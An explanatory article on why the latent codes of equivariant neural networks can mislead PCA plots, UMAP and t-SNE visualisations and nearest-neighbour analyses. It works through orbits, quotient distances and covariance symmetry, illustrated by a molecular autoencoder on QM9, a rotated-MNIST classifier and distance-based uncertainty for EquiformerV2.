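# How equivariant networks can mislead analysis of their latent spaces

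## Equivariant networks and why one object has many codes

An equivariant neural network is one whose output transforms in step with its input. Rotating an image before passing it to a rotation-equivariant network also rotates the features inside the network. Given a molecule's atoms in a new order, a permutation-equivariant network returns the same numbers for the same atoms, in the new order. Such networks are common in molecular simulation, particle physics and medical imaging, where the orientation of a sample or the order of a list is often arbitrary. Equivariance also makes it harder to study a trained network through its internal activations, because they encode the arbitrary orientation or order along with the object.

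A latent code is the vector of internal activations with which a network represents one input. In an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it, the code is the compressed version in the middle. In a classifier, it is the output of some hidden layer. Researchers reduce codes to two dimensions with methods such as principal component analysis, t-SNE or UMAP, then plot them and look for structure. They also interpolate, decoding points along the line between two codes to look for intermediate objects, and cluster, grouping objects whose codes lie close together. These analyses all rely on similar objects having nearby codes. Hansen, Calissano and Feragen (2024) showed in *Interpreting Equivariant Representations* that this assumption can fail badly when the network is equivariant. They acknowledged that experienced developers may already know about the problem, but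 they knew of no earlier work on how to interpret equivariant latent spaces.

### Groups, orbits and poses

A group is a set of transformations, such as all rotations of the plane or all reorderings of a list. It contains the identity, which changes nothing, an inverse that undoes each member, and the combination of any two members. A group acts on a space when each transformation g sends every point x to a point gx, the identity leaves every point in place, and applying g₂ and then g₁ has the same effect as applying the combined transformation g₁g₂. The same group can act on different spaces in different ways. For example, a reordering of atoms shuffles the rows in a list of atoms, but both the rows and the columns in a table of bonds.

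Carbon monoxide has two atoms, so its group of reorderings has two members, one that keeps the order and one that swaps it. Suppose an encoder f assigns 1 to the carbon atom and 3 to the oxygen atom (the values are invented). A file that lists carbon first then has the code (1, 3), and a file that lists oxygen first has the code (3, 1), even though both files describe the same molecule.

A map f is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in the group. It is invariant if f(gx) = f(x), so transforming the input does not change the output. The encoder in the example is equivariant. The sum of the code's two entries is invariant, since it equals 4 in either order, but the first entry alone is neither equivariant nor invariant.

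An equivariant network can give the same object many codes. Let z = f(x) be the code of some object. If the same object arrives transformed, as gx, its code is f(gx) = g f(x) = gz. The set of all codes the object can have, {gz : g in G}, is called the orbit of z. An analyst sees only one member of this orbit, determined by the object's pose, meaning the particular rotation or ordering in which it arrives. As Hansen and colleagues point out, users do not typically choose g. The data collection process determines it, for example through a file format convention or the angle of a camera.

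An orbit can contain many codes or only one. A nine-atom molecule has 9! = 362,880 codes if the entries in its code are all different, and an image under continuous rotation generally has infinitely many. Swapping the atoms in an oxygen molecule, O₂, leaves the input unchanged, so gx = x and hence g f(x) = f(x). The molecule's code must then have two equal entries, such as (2, 2). The codes that every transformation in the group leaves unchanged form the fixed subspace, which for two atoms is the line of codes with equal entries. Most objects have codes outside this subspace, so pose affects their codes.

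The derivation requires the map from input to code to be equivariant, which designers usually ensure by making every layer equivariant. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) proved that, under certain conditions, if a network is equivariant from end to end, then each of its layers is equivariant for some action of the group on the hidden activations, ignoring neurons that take no part in the computation. The action may be trivial, in which case the layer has already dropped the pose. Their proof assumes identifiability, which is roughly the condition that two parameter settings that compute the same function differ only by symmetries of the hidden layers, such as a relabelling of neurons. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for several activation functions, including tanh and sigmoid, but it remains an open problem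 for ReLU, the very common function that replaces negative values with zero.

### The quotient distance

Treating each orbit as a single point removes the ambiguity in theory. The set of all orbits is the quotient space, written Z/G for a latent space Z and a group G, and [z] denotes the orbit of z. An equivariant encoder gives a well-defined map between quotient spaces, because two inputs in the same orbit always have codes in the same orbit. In that sense, the network represents the object independently of its pose, even though the individual code vector varies with pose.

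The quotient distance between two codes is the smallest distance between them over all ways of transforming one of them:

d([z₁], [z₂]) = min over g in G of ‖z₁ − g z₂‖

The ordinary distance between carbon monoxide's two codes, (1, 3) and (3, 1), is √8, or about 2.83, while the quotient distance is 0. If a different molecule has the code (3, 1.5), its ordinary distance from (1, 3) is 2.5, which is less than the distance between carbon monoxide's own two codes. Swapping the entries of (3, 1.5) gives (1.5, 3), which is 0.5 from (1, 3), so the quotient distance between the two molecules is 0.5.

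If the group preserves lengths, as permutations and rotations do, we only need to transform one of the two codes, because ‖g₁z₁ − g₂z₂‖ equals ‖z₁ − g₁⁻¹g₂z₂‖. The triangle inequality also follows from length preservation. If g brings z₂ as close as possible to z₁, and h brings z₃ as close as possible to z₂, then gh brings z₃ to within d([z₁], [z₂]) + d([z₂], [z₃]) of z₁. *Isometry Group of Gromov–Hausdorff Space* (2018) gives the general result that the distance between orbits is a true metric whenever a compact group acts by distance-preserving maps. Finite groups and groups of rotations are compact.

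Working directly in the quotient space is hard because quotient spaces often have curved geometry and singular points, while standard tools for statistics and optimisation assume a flat Euclidean space. Hansen and colleagues see avoiding this difficulty as one of the attractions of equivariant networks, because a designer can train an ordinary network on ordinary vectors and also obtain a map between quotient spaces. Problems arise when somebody later analyses the vectors as though they were the orbits.

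### Why designers want equivariance

Some properties of an object transform with it, and a model's predictions of them should too. When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same, but the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network with this behaviour built in does not have to learn it from examples, and it has far fewer free parameters. For example, an unconstrained linear layer that maps one 9 × 9 table of atom pairs to another has 81 × 81 = 6,561 weights for each pair of input and output channels. If the layer must commute with every reordering of the atoms, it has only 15 free weights per channel pair, however many atoms there are.

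Researchers disagree about whether the advantage persists at scale. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one, both trained to predict the motion of colliding rigid bodies. The equivariant model had lower error at every compute budget tested, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, and by a similar factor throughout. It also needed less data, although the ordinary transformer could close that gap if trained long enough on randomly transformed copies of the examples. The paper also cites prominent models of protein folding and molecular shape whose developers chose not to use equivariance.

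*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) found a stronger effect in networks that predict the energies and forces of molecules. Error fell as a power of training compute for every architecture, but the exponent was better for equivariant designs than for an unconstrained one, and better still for designs that carry more detailed geometric features, so in these results the gap widens with scale. Adding a term to the training loss that penalizes breaking the symmetry did not seem to bring the same benefit. The two studies used different tasks and architectures, so it remains unclear whether the gap generally grows with scale, but both give designers a reason to keep building equivariant networks.

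An invariant code would avoid this ambiguity. A classifier can use one because an image's label does not depend on its rotation, so the network can discard the pose at any stage. An autoencoder needs the pose because its training loss compares the output with the input entry by entry, in the input's original pose. Suppose an invariant encoder gives carbon monoxide the same code in both atom orders. The decoder then produces the same output for both. If that output lists carbon first, it is wrong whenever the input listed oxygen first.

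Winter, Bertolini and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unsupervised Learning of Group Invariant and Equivariant Representations* that, in general, a decoder can reconstruct an object from an invariant code only up to a transformation in the group. They add a second output that predicts the missing transformation. The decoder rebuilds the object in a standard pose, and the network then applies the predicted transformation to restore the original pose. The standard pose is arbitrary, and a different decoder or random initialisation will lead to another. Marchetti, Tegnér and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition*, likewise split the latent space into an invariant part and a part that records the pose.

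Early autoencoders for graphs aligned each output with its input before computing the loss, which added a lot of computation to training. Some later models instead use equivariant codes, which carry the pose through the network with the rest of the input. These models don't have to predict the pose separately or align the output, but the same coordinates of the code describe both the pose and the object.

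### The molecular autoencoder and the digit classifier

Hansen and colleagues studied one network for each of two common symmetries. In both, they found structure in invariant versions of the codes that was hidden in the raw codes. Their molecular model is a permutation-equivariant variational autoencoder. A variational autoencoder's encoder outputs a normal distribution over codes instead of a single code, and its decoder rebuilds the input from a sample of that distribution. The training loss penalizes distributions that are far from a standard normal, so that samples from a standard normal can serve as codes for new objects.

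The molecules come from QM9, which Ramakrishnan, Dral and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Quantum chemistry structures and properties of 134 kilo molecules*. QM9 contains 133,885 small organic molecules with at most nine heavy (non-hydrogen) atoms, along with computed properties such as energies and dipole moments. Hansen and colleagues used 80% of the data for training and 10% each for validation and testing. They reduced each molecule to a graph that records the type of every heavy atom and bond, and added blank atoms and bonds so that all graphs had the same size. The network receives no three-dimensional coordinates, so the order of the atoms is the only pose.

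Its encoder has four linear equivariant layers. The first combines the atoms and bonds into a table with an entry for every pair of atoms, the next two each transform the table into a new one, and the last reduces it to one latent number per atom. The decoder uses four layers to turn these numbers back into atom types and bond types. Simple nonlinear and normalising steps between the layers preserve the equivariance. Training ran for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.0001.

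The training doesn't favour any atom order. Reordering a molecule's atoms reorders the entries of the encoder's distribution, and the standard normal distribution treats all coordinates alike, so the penalty is unchanged. The reconstruction error is also unchanged, because it is a sum over atoms and bonds. But the dataset may list atoms in some orders more often than others, so Hansen and colleagues shuffled each molecule's atoms at random before computing the raw codes. This makes every pose of an object equally likely in the data, a condition called uniform poses.

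The other model classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, which Hansen and colleagues augmented with rotated images. Its group is SO(2), the group of all rotations of the plane, and its main components are steerable convolutions. An ordinary convolution applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so shifting the image shifts the features. A steerable convolution also constrains the weights within the filter, so rotating the image transforms the features by a rule the designer fixed in advance.

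Weiler and Cesa (2019) describe such rules in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* with two examples. When an image rotates, a grey value moves to a new position unchanged, while an arrow marking an edge's direction moves and also rotates. More complicated features break down into irreducible components, which are blocks of coordinates that the group mixes only among themselves and that cannot be split further. For SO(2), these are single numbers that stay constant and pairs of numbers that rotate by the image's rotation angle or a whole multiple of it.

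The classifier has six steerable convolutions, two each with 16, 32 and 64 feature maps, and each convolution uses one invariant and one rotating type of component. The activation function between them treats a feature vector as a description of a function over all rotations. According to the documentation for QUVA Lab's escnn library, the software evaluates that function at a finite number of rotations, so equivariance is approximate for angles in between. The final stages keep only invariant quantities and pass them to a conventional classification network, so the design gives an upright 4 and the same 4 on its side the same label. Hansen and colleagues took their latent codes from the equivariant features before those stages, where the two images still have different codes.

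## What two-dimensional plots show

Analysts often start with a two-dimensional plot of the latent codes, and principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest standard way to make one. PCA uses only means, variances and covariances, so its effect on the codes of an equivariant network can be calculated exactly. If every pose is equally likely, the symmetry determines much of the plot, whatever the network has learned.

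### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the directions in which a set of codes varies most. The covariance matrix Σ is the average of (z − μ)(z − μ)ᵀ over all codes z, where μ is their mean. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and its other entries are the covariances between pairs of coordinates. The variance of the codes along a unit vector u is uᵀΣu. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance, and the second is the direction with the largest variance among those perpendicular to the first.

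Each of these directions u is an eigenvector of Σ, so Σu = λu, where the eigenvalue λ is the variance along u. A two-dimensional PCA plot places each code z at the point (u₁ᵀ(z − μ), u₂ᵀ(z − μ)) and drops its components along the other directions.

PCA's axes are unique, up to sign, only if the eigenvalues differ. If two eigenvalues are equal, every direction in the plane of their eigenvectors has the same variance, so any two perpendicular directions in that plane can serve as the principal components.

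### The mean code of a class

The derivation assumes that the group acts on the codes through orthogonal matrices (linear maps that preserve lengths), that poses are uniformly distributed, and that there are enough codes for averages over the data to be close to their expected values.

Let w be an object's code in some reference pose. Its code in the data is gw, where g is equally likely to be any member of the group, so the object's mean code m is the average of gw over all g. Applying any transformation h in the group to m gives the average of hgw. This is the same average, because hg runs through the whole group as g does, so hm = m. The mean code of every object therefore lies in the fixed subspace, and so does the mean code of a class, which is an average of these vectors.

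In the earlier example, carbon monoxide has the codes (1, 3) and (3, 1), depending on the order of its atoms. Their mean is (2, 2), which is the example's code for an oxygen molecule. For nine atoms, averaging over all orders replaces every entry with the average entry, so the mean codes of two classes can differ in only one number. For a pair of coordinates that rotates with the image, the fixed subspace contains only the origin, so every class has the same mean.

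### Why the eigenvalues repeat

If poses are uniformly distributed, applying any transformation g in the group to the whole dataset leaves the distribution of codes unchanged. The covariance matrix Σ must also stay the same, so gΣgᵀ = Σ. Because g is orthogonal, gᵀ is its inverse, so Σ commutes with every g in the group (gΣ = Σg).

Suppose u is an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue λ. Then Σ(gu) = gΣu = λ(gu), so gu is also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The transformed copies of u span a subspace that the group maps to itself, and any such subspace contains at least one whole irreducible component. Therefore λ occurs at least as many times as that component has dimensions.

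This is a case of Schur's lemma, a basic result about linear maps that commute with a group. It implies that Σ cannot mix irreducible components of different types, and that within a single component it multiplies every direction by the same number. If the latent space contains several copies of one type of component, as it does in networks with many channels, Σ can mix the copies, but the eigenvalues still repeat. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) proves this result for the codes of equivariant encoders. *Group Symmetric Robust Covariance Estimation* (Soloveychik, Trushin and Wiesel, 2014) notes that the usual block-diagonal theorem holds over the complex numbers. The eigenvector argument above doesn't need complex numbers, because a real covariance matrix is symmetric and so has real eigenvectors.

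*Fast Steerable Principal Component Analysis* (Zhao, Shkolnisky and Singer, 2014) applies PCA to cryo-electron microscopy pictures of molecules, where every rotation in the image plane is equally likely. The PCA includes all rotations and reflections of each picture. The mean picture is therefore radially symmetric, as any picture in the fixed subspace must be. Each principal component is a pattern with some number of waves around the centre. Every pattern with at least one wave is paired with a rotated copy of itself that has the same variance.

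### When the assumptions fail

The mean result requires only a linear action, but the covariance result also requires the action to be orthogonal, as permutations and rotations are. Uniform poses are a stronger requirement, because they depend on how the data were collected or prepared. For example, if most digits in a dataset are upright, their mean codes can lie well outside the fixed subspace.

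Wang tested the covariance result on simulated motion under a central force, using data with no preferred direction. Wang measured how much Σ changed, relative to its size, when the codes were rotated. The change was about 0.0003 for an equivariant encoder and 1.04 for an ordinary network trained in the same way. Within each rotating pair of coordinates, the two variances were almost equal. In an earlier version of the test, the data were not rotationally symmetric, and the two networks differed only by a factor of about two.

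With a finite sample, eigenvalues that should be equal come out slightly different, so PCA software still returns a definite set of axes. Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, show that these axes are arbitrary. They drew 25 datasets from a two-dimensional normal distribution with equal variance in every direction, and the principal components pointed in all directions. Each new sample can give completely different axes, however large the sample is.

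Szwagier and Pennec also provide a rule for deciding when two neighbouring eigenvalues are too close to tell apart. They compare a normal distribution in which the two are equal with one in which they differ, and prefer the simpler model unless the data justify the extra parameters. With 1,000 samples, the rule treats two eigenvalues as equal if the smaller is less than 21% below the larger. When eigenvalues are this close, they recommend interpreting the subspace that the corresponding components span instead of the individual axes. For an equivariant network with uniform poses, an analyst can tell from the group in advance which eigenvalues must be equal.

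### Nine reordered coordinates

The molecular autoencoder has one latent number per atom and nine atom positions. If every order is equally likely, all nine coordinates must have the same variance v, and every pair must have the same covariance c. Shah and Chandrasekaran (2011), in *Group Symmetry and Covariance Regularization*, use this matrix as a standard example. It can be written as

Σ = (v − c)I + cJ

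where I is the identity matrix and J is the 9 × 9 matrix of ones.

Multiplying J by the vector of nine ones gives nine times that vector, so the vector of ones is an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue (v − c) + 9c = v + 8c. Multiplying J by any vector whose entries sum to zero gives zero, so all such vectors are eigenvectors with eigenvalue v − c. They form an eight-dimensional space, which is an irreducible component of the group of reorderings, so v − c occurs eight times and v + 8c once.

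A plotted coordinate uᵀz is independent of atom order only if u lies in the fixed subspace. Here, that subspace is the line through the vector of ones. The two axes of a PCA plot are perpendicular, so at most one of them can be independent of atom order. Whether either of them is depends on the sign of c:

| Variance v | Covariance c | Eigenvalue along the vector of ones | Eigenvalue in the other eight directions | Axes of the PCA plot |
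|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.8 | One independent of atom order, one dependent on it |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | Both dependent on atom order |

With c = 0.2, the first axis shows the average entry of the code, and the second is an arbitrary direction in the eight-dimensional space. With c = −0.1, both axes lie in that space. Here the average entry, which is the only linear coordinate that does not depend on atom order, has the smallest variance, so PCA discards it.

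Along an order-dependent axis, every molecule has the same mean position over its possible atom orders, because its mean code has no component in that direction. A molecule's chemical properties therefore cannot shift the centre of its cloud of points, but they can affect the cloud's width, since a molecule whose entries differ greatly moves further when its atoms are reordered. For example, before centring, carbon monoxide's coordinate along the axis (1, −1)/√2 is −√2 if the file lists carbon first and +√2 if it lists oxygen first. Its coordinate along (1, 1)/√2 is the same in both cases.

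If c = 0, all nine eigenvalues are equal and PCA can return any axes. The variational autoencoder's training loss may push the codes towards this case, because its target, the standard normal distribution, has v = 1 and c = 0. Hansen and colleagues do not give values of v and c for their trained model, so it is unclear how close its codes are to this case.

### Concentric rings

Suppose that a code is a single pair of coordinates that rotates with the image. Suppose also that codes for objects in class A lie at distance 1 from the origin, and codes for objects in class B at distance 2. If all angles are equally likely, the plot shows two concentric rings, one for each class.

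Both classes have their mean at the origin. A ring of radius r has variance r²/2 in every direction, so the variances are 0.5 for class A and 2 for class B. If the classes are equally common, the combined covariance matrix is 1.25 times the identity, so its two eigenvalues are equal. PCA can therefore rotate the plot by any angle without changing the variance along either axis.

In this example, a threshold on a code's distance from the origin classifies every object correctly, but the best straight line classifies only two thirds correctly. Comparing the class means shows no difference. In real data, the distance also varies within a class, so the rings thicken and may merge into overlapping discs.

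A network with many channels has many rotating pairs, and PCA may combine several of them in one plot. If the two largest eigenvalues are equal and belong to one such pair, and all the others are smaller, rotating an image moves its point around a circle centred on the origin. The point's angle then depends on the image's pose. Only its distance from the origin is independent of pose, so for digits that distance alone would have to distinguish ten classes.

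The digit classifier's codes also include invariant features, whose means can differ between classes. These features appear in the plot only if they vary more than the rotating ones. If the codes still include each feature's position in the image, rotating the image moves even the invariant features, and only combinations such as their average over the image stay fixed.

### The plots of molecules and digits

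Hansen and colleagues made PCA plots of the molecular codes, colouring the points in each plot by one property of the molecules. One row of plots showed the raw codes, and another showed an invariant version made by sorting the entries of each code. In the raw plots, molecules with similar properties were not close together, which wrongly suggested that the data had no structure. The colours followed a clear pattern in the plots of the invariant version. The molecules were from the test set according to the paper's text, but from the training set according to the figure's caption.

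They did the same with the digit classifier, colouring the codes of MNIST training images by label. The raw codes appeared to carry very little signal when plotted. When they passed the same codes through a random linear map whose output does not change under rotation, the digits formed clear groups. An analyst who saw only the raw plots might have concluded that neither network had learned anything useful.

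Hansen and colleagues attribute the difference to the many possible codes of each object and do not discuss eigenvalues. Using the covariance algebra to explain the plots is therefore an inference. It is better supported for the molecules, because permutations are orthogonal, the atoms were shuffled to make poses uniform, and even the test set has about 13,000 molecules. If the shuffle included the blank atoms that pad smaller molecules, the algebra implies that at least one axis of each raw plot depended on atom order. It does not explain why the other axis showed no pattern. That axis may also have depended on atom order, or the average entry may have had little to do with the properties.

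For the digits, the inference also assumes that the augmentation made all rotation angles equally likely, which the paper does not state. The classifier is only approximately equivariant at some angles, so its eigenvalues would be only approximately paired. It is also unclear how much of the variance in its raw codes came from invariant features.

The evidence from these plots is visual. The paper gives no score for how well the colours separate and does not report how much of the variance the two plotted components capture. It also fits PCA separately to the raw and invariant codes, so the plots have different axes. Sorting may also make a PCA plot more informative because sorted entries tend to rise and fall together, which can concentrate more of the variance in the first components. Even so, the contrast supports the narrower conclusion that a raw plot without visible structure is poor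 evidence that the network has learned no structure.

The invariant plots do not show what the network has learned about molecules either. A colour pattern could reflect a detailed representation of chemical structure, or only which atoms are present. Plots from an untrained network with the same architecture would help distinguish these explanations.

### t-SNE and UMAP

The eigenvalue argument does not apply to nonlinear methods, which do not choose axes from the covariance matrix, but they can still have the same problem because of the distances they use. UMAP first builds a weighted graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points in the plane so that the layout matches the graph (McInnes, Healy and Melville, *UMAP*, 2018). *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) places t-SNE in the same family.

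The distance used to find neighbours is typically Euclidean, according to *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020). On raw equivariant codes, this distance can link different objects in similar poses and fail to link the same object in different poses, as in the carbon monoxide example. The layout stage cannot correct these errors because it uses only the graph. *MAPLE* (2026), which proposes a different way to build the graph, notes that any mismatch at that stage carries over directly into the final layout.

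This does less harm when the data cover the poses densely. With enough points on the two concentric rings, each point's nearest neighbours all lie on its own ring, so a neighbour graph can separate the classes even though their means coincide. About 100 evenly spaced points per ring are enough when the graph uses 15 neighbours per point. The molecules cannot be covered this densely, because a single nine-atom molecule can have more codes than there are molecules in QM9.

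An analyst can also change the graph, for example by giving UMAP the quotient distance instead of its default. For a related method, *G-invariant diffusion maps* (2023) builds the graph from all transformed copies of every data point.

Similar plots can arise without an equivariant network. *ShapeEmbed* (2025) compares t-SNE plots of rotated MNIST digits from two encoders. An ordinary variational autoencoder's codes did not separate the digits, while an encoder designed to ignore rotation produced codes that grouped them by class. The second encoder also ignores size and was designed for shape outlines, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rotation.

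Colouring a plot by pose as well as by class can help to show what has shaped its layout. *seq-JEPA* (2025) colours UMAP plots of codes for images of three-dimensional objects once by object class and once by rotation angle. In the plots coloured by angle, the paper interprets smooth colour gradients as a sign that the codes are equivariant, and weaker gradients as a sign that they are less so. The same arrangement could look like noise in a plot coloured only by class.

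## Distances and nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour methods rank stored codes by their distance from a query code and use the closest ones, for example to predict a property or judge how unusual the query is. Euclidean distance between equivariant codes depends on the objects' poses as well as the objects themselves, so the ranking can be wrong even if the network represents every object well.

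### A reversed ranking

Suppose a permutation-equivariant network gives a three-atom molecule the code (5, 0, 1). A database contains the same molecule with its atoms in another order, and also a different molecule:

| Stored code | Molecule | Ordinary distance from (5, 0, 1) | Quotient distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 5) | Same | 6.48 | 0 |
| (4, 2, 2) | Different | 2.45 | 2.45 |

By ordinary distance, the different molecule, (4, 2, 2), is closer to the query than the stored copy is. The copy's values have six possible orders, and only (5, 0, 1) and (5, 1, 0) would make the copy closer.

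The quotient distance is never larger than the ordinary distance, because it is a minimum over transformations that include the identity. If two raw codes are close together, their orbits are too. A search by ordinary distance therefore goes wrong only when it misses similar objects in other poses and lists less similar ones in their place.

Averaging over poses shows which objects tend to take those places. Assume again that the group acts by orthogonal matrices and that poses are uniformly distributed. Write an object's code as z = m + r, where m is its mean code over all poses and r is the remainder. Transformations leave m fixed but move r, which averages to zero. For two objects in independent random poses, the cross terms vanish, and the average squared distance is

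‖m₁ − m₂‖² + ‖r₁‖² + ‖r₂‖²

No term compares r₁ with r₂, although the remainder r accounts for eight of the nine dimensions of a nine-atom code. The query's ‖r₁‖² is the same in every comparison, so it does not affect the ranking. On average, codes therefore rank as nearer when their mean is close to the query's and their remainder is small, whether or not the remainders match.

In the example, the query has m = (2, 2, 2) and r = (3, −2, −1). Its average squared distance is 28 from a randomly ordered copy of the same molecule, but 18 from the different molecule. A molecule with the code (2, 2, 2) would be closer still, with a squared distance of 14 in every order.

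Individual distances vary around these averages, and, as with neighbour graphs, the problem shrinks when the data cover the poses densely.

### Predicting properties and digits

Hansen and colleagues compared neighbours in their molecular model's latent space using k-nearest-neighbour regression on about 13,000 test molecules from QM9. This method typically predicts a molecule's property by averaging that property over the k molecules with the closest codes. They measured the mean absolute error with raw, sorted and pooled codes for several properties and a range of k. Sorting preserves the quotient distance exactly, while pooling replaces the entries with a summary such as their sum.

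The sorted codes consistently gave the lowest error. The choice of code matters less as k grows, because when k equals the number of stored molecules, every code gives the overall average as its prediction.

Raw distance can make identical molecules look different because it depends on atom order. Pooled codes, like sorted codes, don't depend on atom order, so pose cannot explain why they did worse than sorted codes. A likelier reason is that pooling loses information. The model has only one latent number per atom, so summing reduces the whole code to a single number. The codes (5, 0, 1) and (2, 2, 2) both sum to 6, although the quotient distance between them is 3.74, so pooling can make different molecules look identical.

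For the digits, Hansen and colleagues used a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the most common label among its neighbours. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of images assigned to a class that belong there) with recall (the share of images in a class that the classifier finds). The F1 score was higher after a random invariant linear map than on the raw codes. The map removes pose but can also change the number of coordinates, and the experiment does not separate these two effects.

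### Distance as a warning

In chemistry, distances between codes can help a user decide whether to trust a prediction. An interatomic potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. Machine-learned potentials are a faster substitute for density functional theory (DFT), a standard quantum-mechanical method. They can make large errors on structures unlike their training data, so an unusually large distance between a structure's code and those of the training data could serve as a warning.

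Musielewicz, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Uncertainty Estimation of Graph Neural Network Potentials*, tested this idea on EquiformerV2, which at the time led the Open Catalyst Project's leaderboard for catalyst materials. The task was to predict the energy of a molecule on a catalyst surface after relaxation, in which software moves the atoms until their energy reaches a minimum. One search method that uses such models matches or beats the result from density functional theory (DFT) about 87% of the time if DFT checks its most promising candidates. Without DFT, its success rate falls to 56%, so users need to know which predictions to check.

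### Spherical-harmonic degrees

EquiformerV2 uses features that rotate with its input. Like the digit classifier's features, they break down into irreducible components, but for rotations in three dimensions each component has an odd number of coordinates (1, 3, 5, 7 and so on). A component of degree l has 2l + 1 coordinates, one for each spherical harmonic of that degree. Spherical harmonics are standard patterns on the surface of a sphere, and rotating one gives a combination of patterns of the same degree.

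Degree 0 is a constant pattern, so a degree-0 feature is a plain number. The three coordinates of a degree-1 feature rotate like an arrow. *Equivariant Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix that illustrates degree 2. The matrix has six independent entries. The sum of its diagonal is a degree-0 number that describes overall size, and the remaining five dimensions form a degree-2 component that describes shape and direction.

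Only degree 0 has invariant coordinates. An irreducible component cannot be split, so rotations leave either every vector in it unchanged or only the zero vector. In every degree above 0, rotations change some vectors, so only the zero vector stays unchanged. No weighted sum of higher-degree coordinates is therefore invariant either, although some nonlinear quantities are, such as a component's length.

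A full set of coordinates up to degree 4 contains 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25 numbers, only one of which is invariant. *EquiformerV3* (2026) explains that the amount of computation required had limited the degrees the original Equiformer could use. *EquiformerV2* (2023) made higher degrees practical with a type of convolution that needs less computation, and achieved the best results at the time on two large catalyst datasets. The higher degrees also added coordinates that depend on pose.

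### What the distances predicted

Musielewicz and colleagues expected these coordinates to add noise to distances, so they compared codes that used all degrees with codes that used only degree 0. They stored codes for 460,000 relaxed training structures. For each atom in a new structure, they found the distance from its code to the closest stored atom's code, then took the mean, sum or maximum of these distances. They also tried averaging the codes over all atoms and measuring one distance per structure. They used 25,000 structures similar to the training data to convert distances into expected errors, and tested the result on another 25,000 from outside the training domain.

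They also made UMAP plots of atoms from a subset of structures with three metals. Both types of code separated the metals from the atoms of the adsorbed molecules. When the codes included all degrees, copper, palladium and platinum formed one overlapping cloud. When they included only degree 0, copper formed its own clusters, while palladium and platinum still overlapped. This makes chemical sense, because palladium and platinum are in the same group of the periodic table and copper is in a different one.

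To score the uncertainty estimates, Musielewicz and colleagues sorted the test structures into 20 bins by expected error and compared the expected and actual errors in each bin. The score, called parity R², is 1 if they agree in every bin. A negative score means that the expected errors fit worse than a constant equal to the average actual error. All the scores below are for predicting EquiformerV2's errors:

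| Source of the code | System mean | Atom mean | Atom sum | Atom maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EquiformerV2 atoms, all degrees | −14.709 | 0.813 | 0.672 | −0.078 |
| EquiformerV2 atoms, degree 0 | −0.628 | 0.866 | 0.826 | 0.842 |
| EquiformerV2 edges, degree 0 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.882 | 0.548 |
| GemNet-OC atoms | 0.818 | 0.932 | 0.952 | 0.924 |

GemNet-OC, whose codes are invariant throughout, is a less accurate potential than EquiformerV2, but its latent distances predicted EquiformerV2's errors better than EquiformerV2's own latent distances did.

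### How much of the difference comes from pose

With the code that scored −14.709, bins with larger expected errors tended to have smaller actual errors. The score is so low partly because of pooling. Even the degree-0 atom codes, which are invariant, scored below zero when averaged over the system. Averaging can hide an unusual atom among ordinary ones, and it can cancel features that point in opposite directions.

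The atom-mean scores allow a fairer comparison because the pooling method and the source of the code stay fixed. Dropping the higher degrees, which leaves an invariant code, raised the score from 0.813 to 0.866 for atom codes and from 0.745 to 0.910 for edge codes. These gains are much smaller than the system-mean scores imply.

Switching from atoms to edges also helped. Both codes are invariant at degree 0, yet the edge code scored 0.910 and the atom code 0.866. Part of the difference between −14.709 for atoms with all degrees and 0.808 for edges with degree 0 therefore comes from the switch to edges rather than from removing pose.

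One result counts against another possible explanation, that the degree-0 code scores better because it is much shorter than the full one. EquiformerV2 rotates each edge's features so that the edge lies along a fixed axis, which makes one coordinate of each degree invariant. Adding these invariant coordinates from degrees 1 to 4 to the degree-0 code made it five times as long, but the score was almost the same, at 0.906.

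A stronger test would compare the degree-0 code with an equally long random selection of coordinates from the full code. Another would rotate each structure and measure how far its code moves. Musielewicz and colleagues report neither test, so the size of the pose effect remains uncertain.

The choice of code still affects whether distance looks better than an ensemble, the most widely used alternative. An ensemble uses the disagreement between several models' predictions as its measure of uncertainty. The best ensemble had a parity R² of 0.905. Distances on EquiformerV2's full atom codes scored lower, those on its degree-0 edge codes scored about the same, and those on GemNet-OC's codes scored higher.

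The result also depends on the evaluation metric. Rank correlation measures how well an uncertainty estimate orders predictions from most to least reliable, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.468 for the GemNet-OC distance and 0.585 for an ensemble trained on different subsets of the data. The ensemble might therefore be better for finding the worst predictions, though the distance might be better for estimating the likely size of an error.

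### Uncertainty in newer potentials

Some newer potentials measure distance using invariant features. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, added such a measure to GRACE, a family of potentials trained on materials from across the periodic table. In a two-layer model, the method takes 7,194 degree-0 features for each atom, compresses them into 128 numbers with a random projection, and appends three measures of the features' overall size. It then measures the distance to the nearest cluster of training atoms of the same element. If the result is above 1, the method classes the atom as outside the training data.

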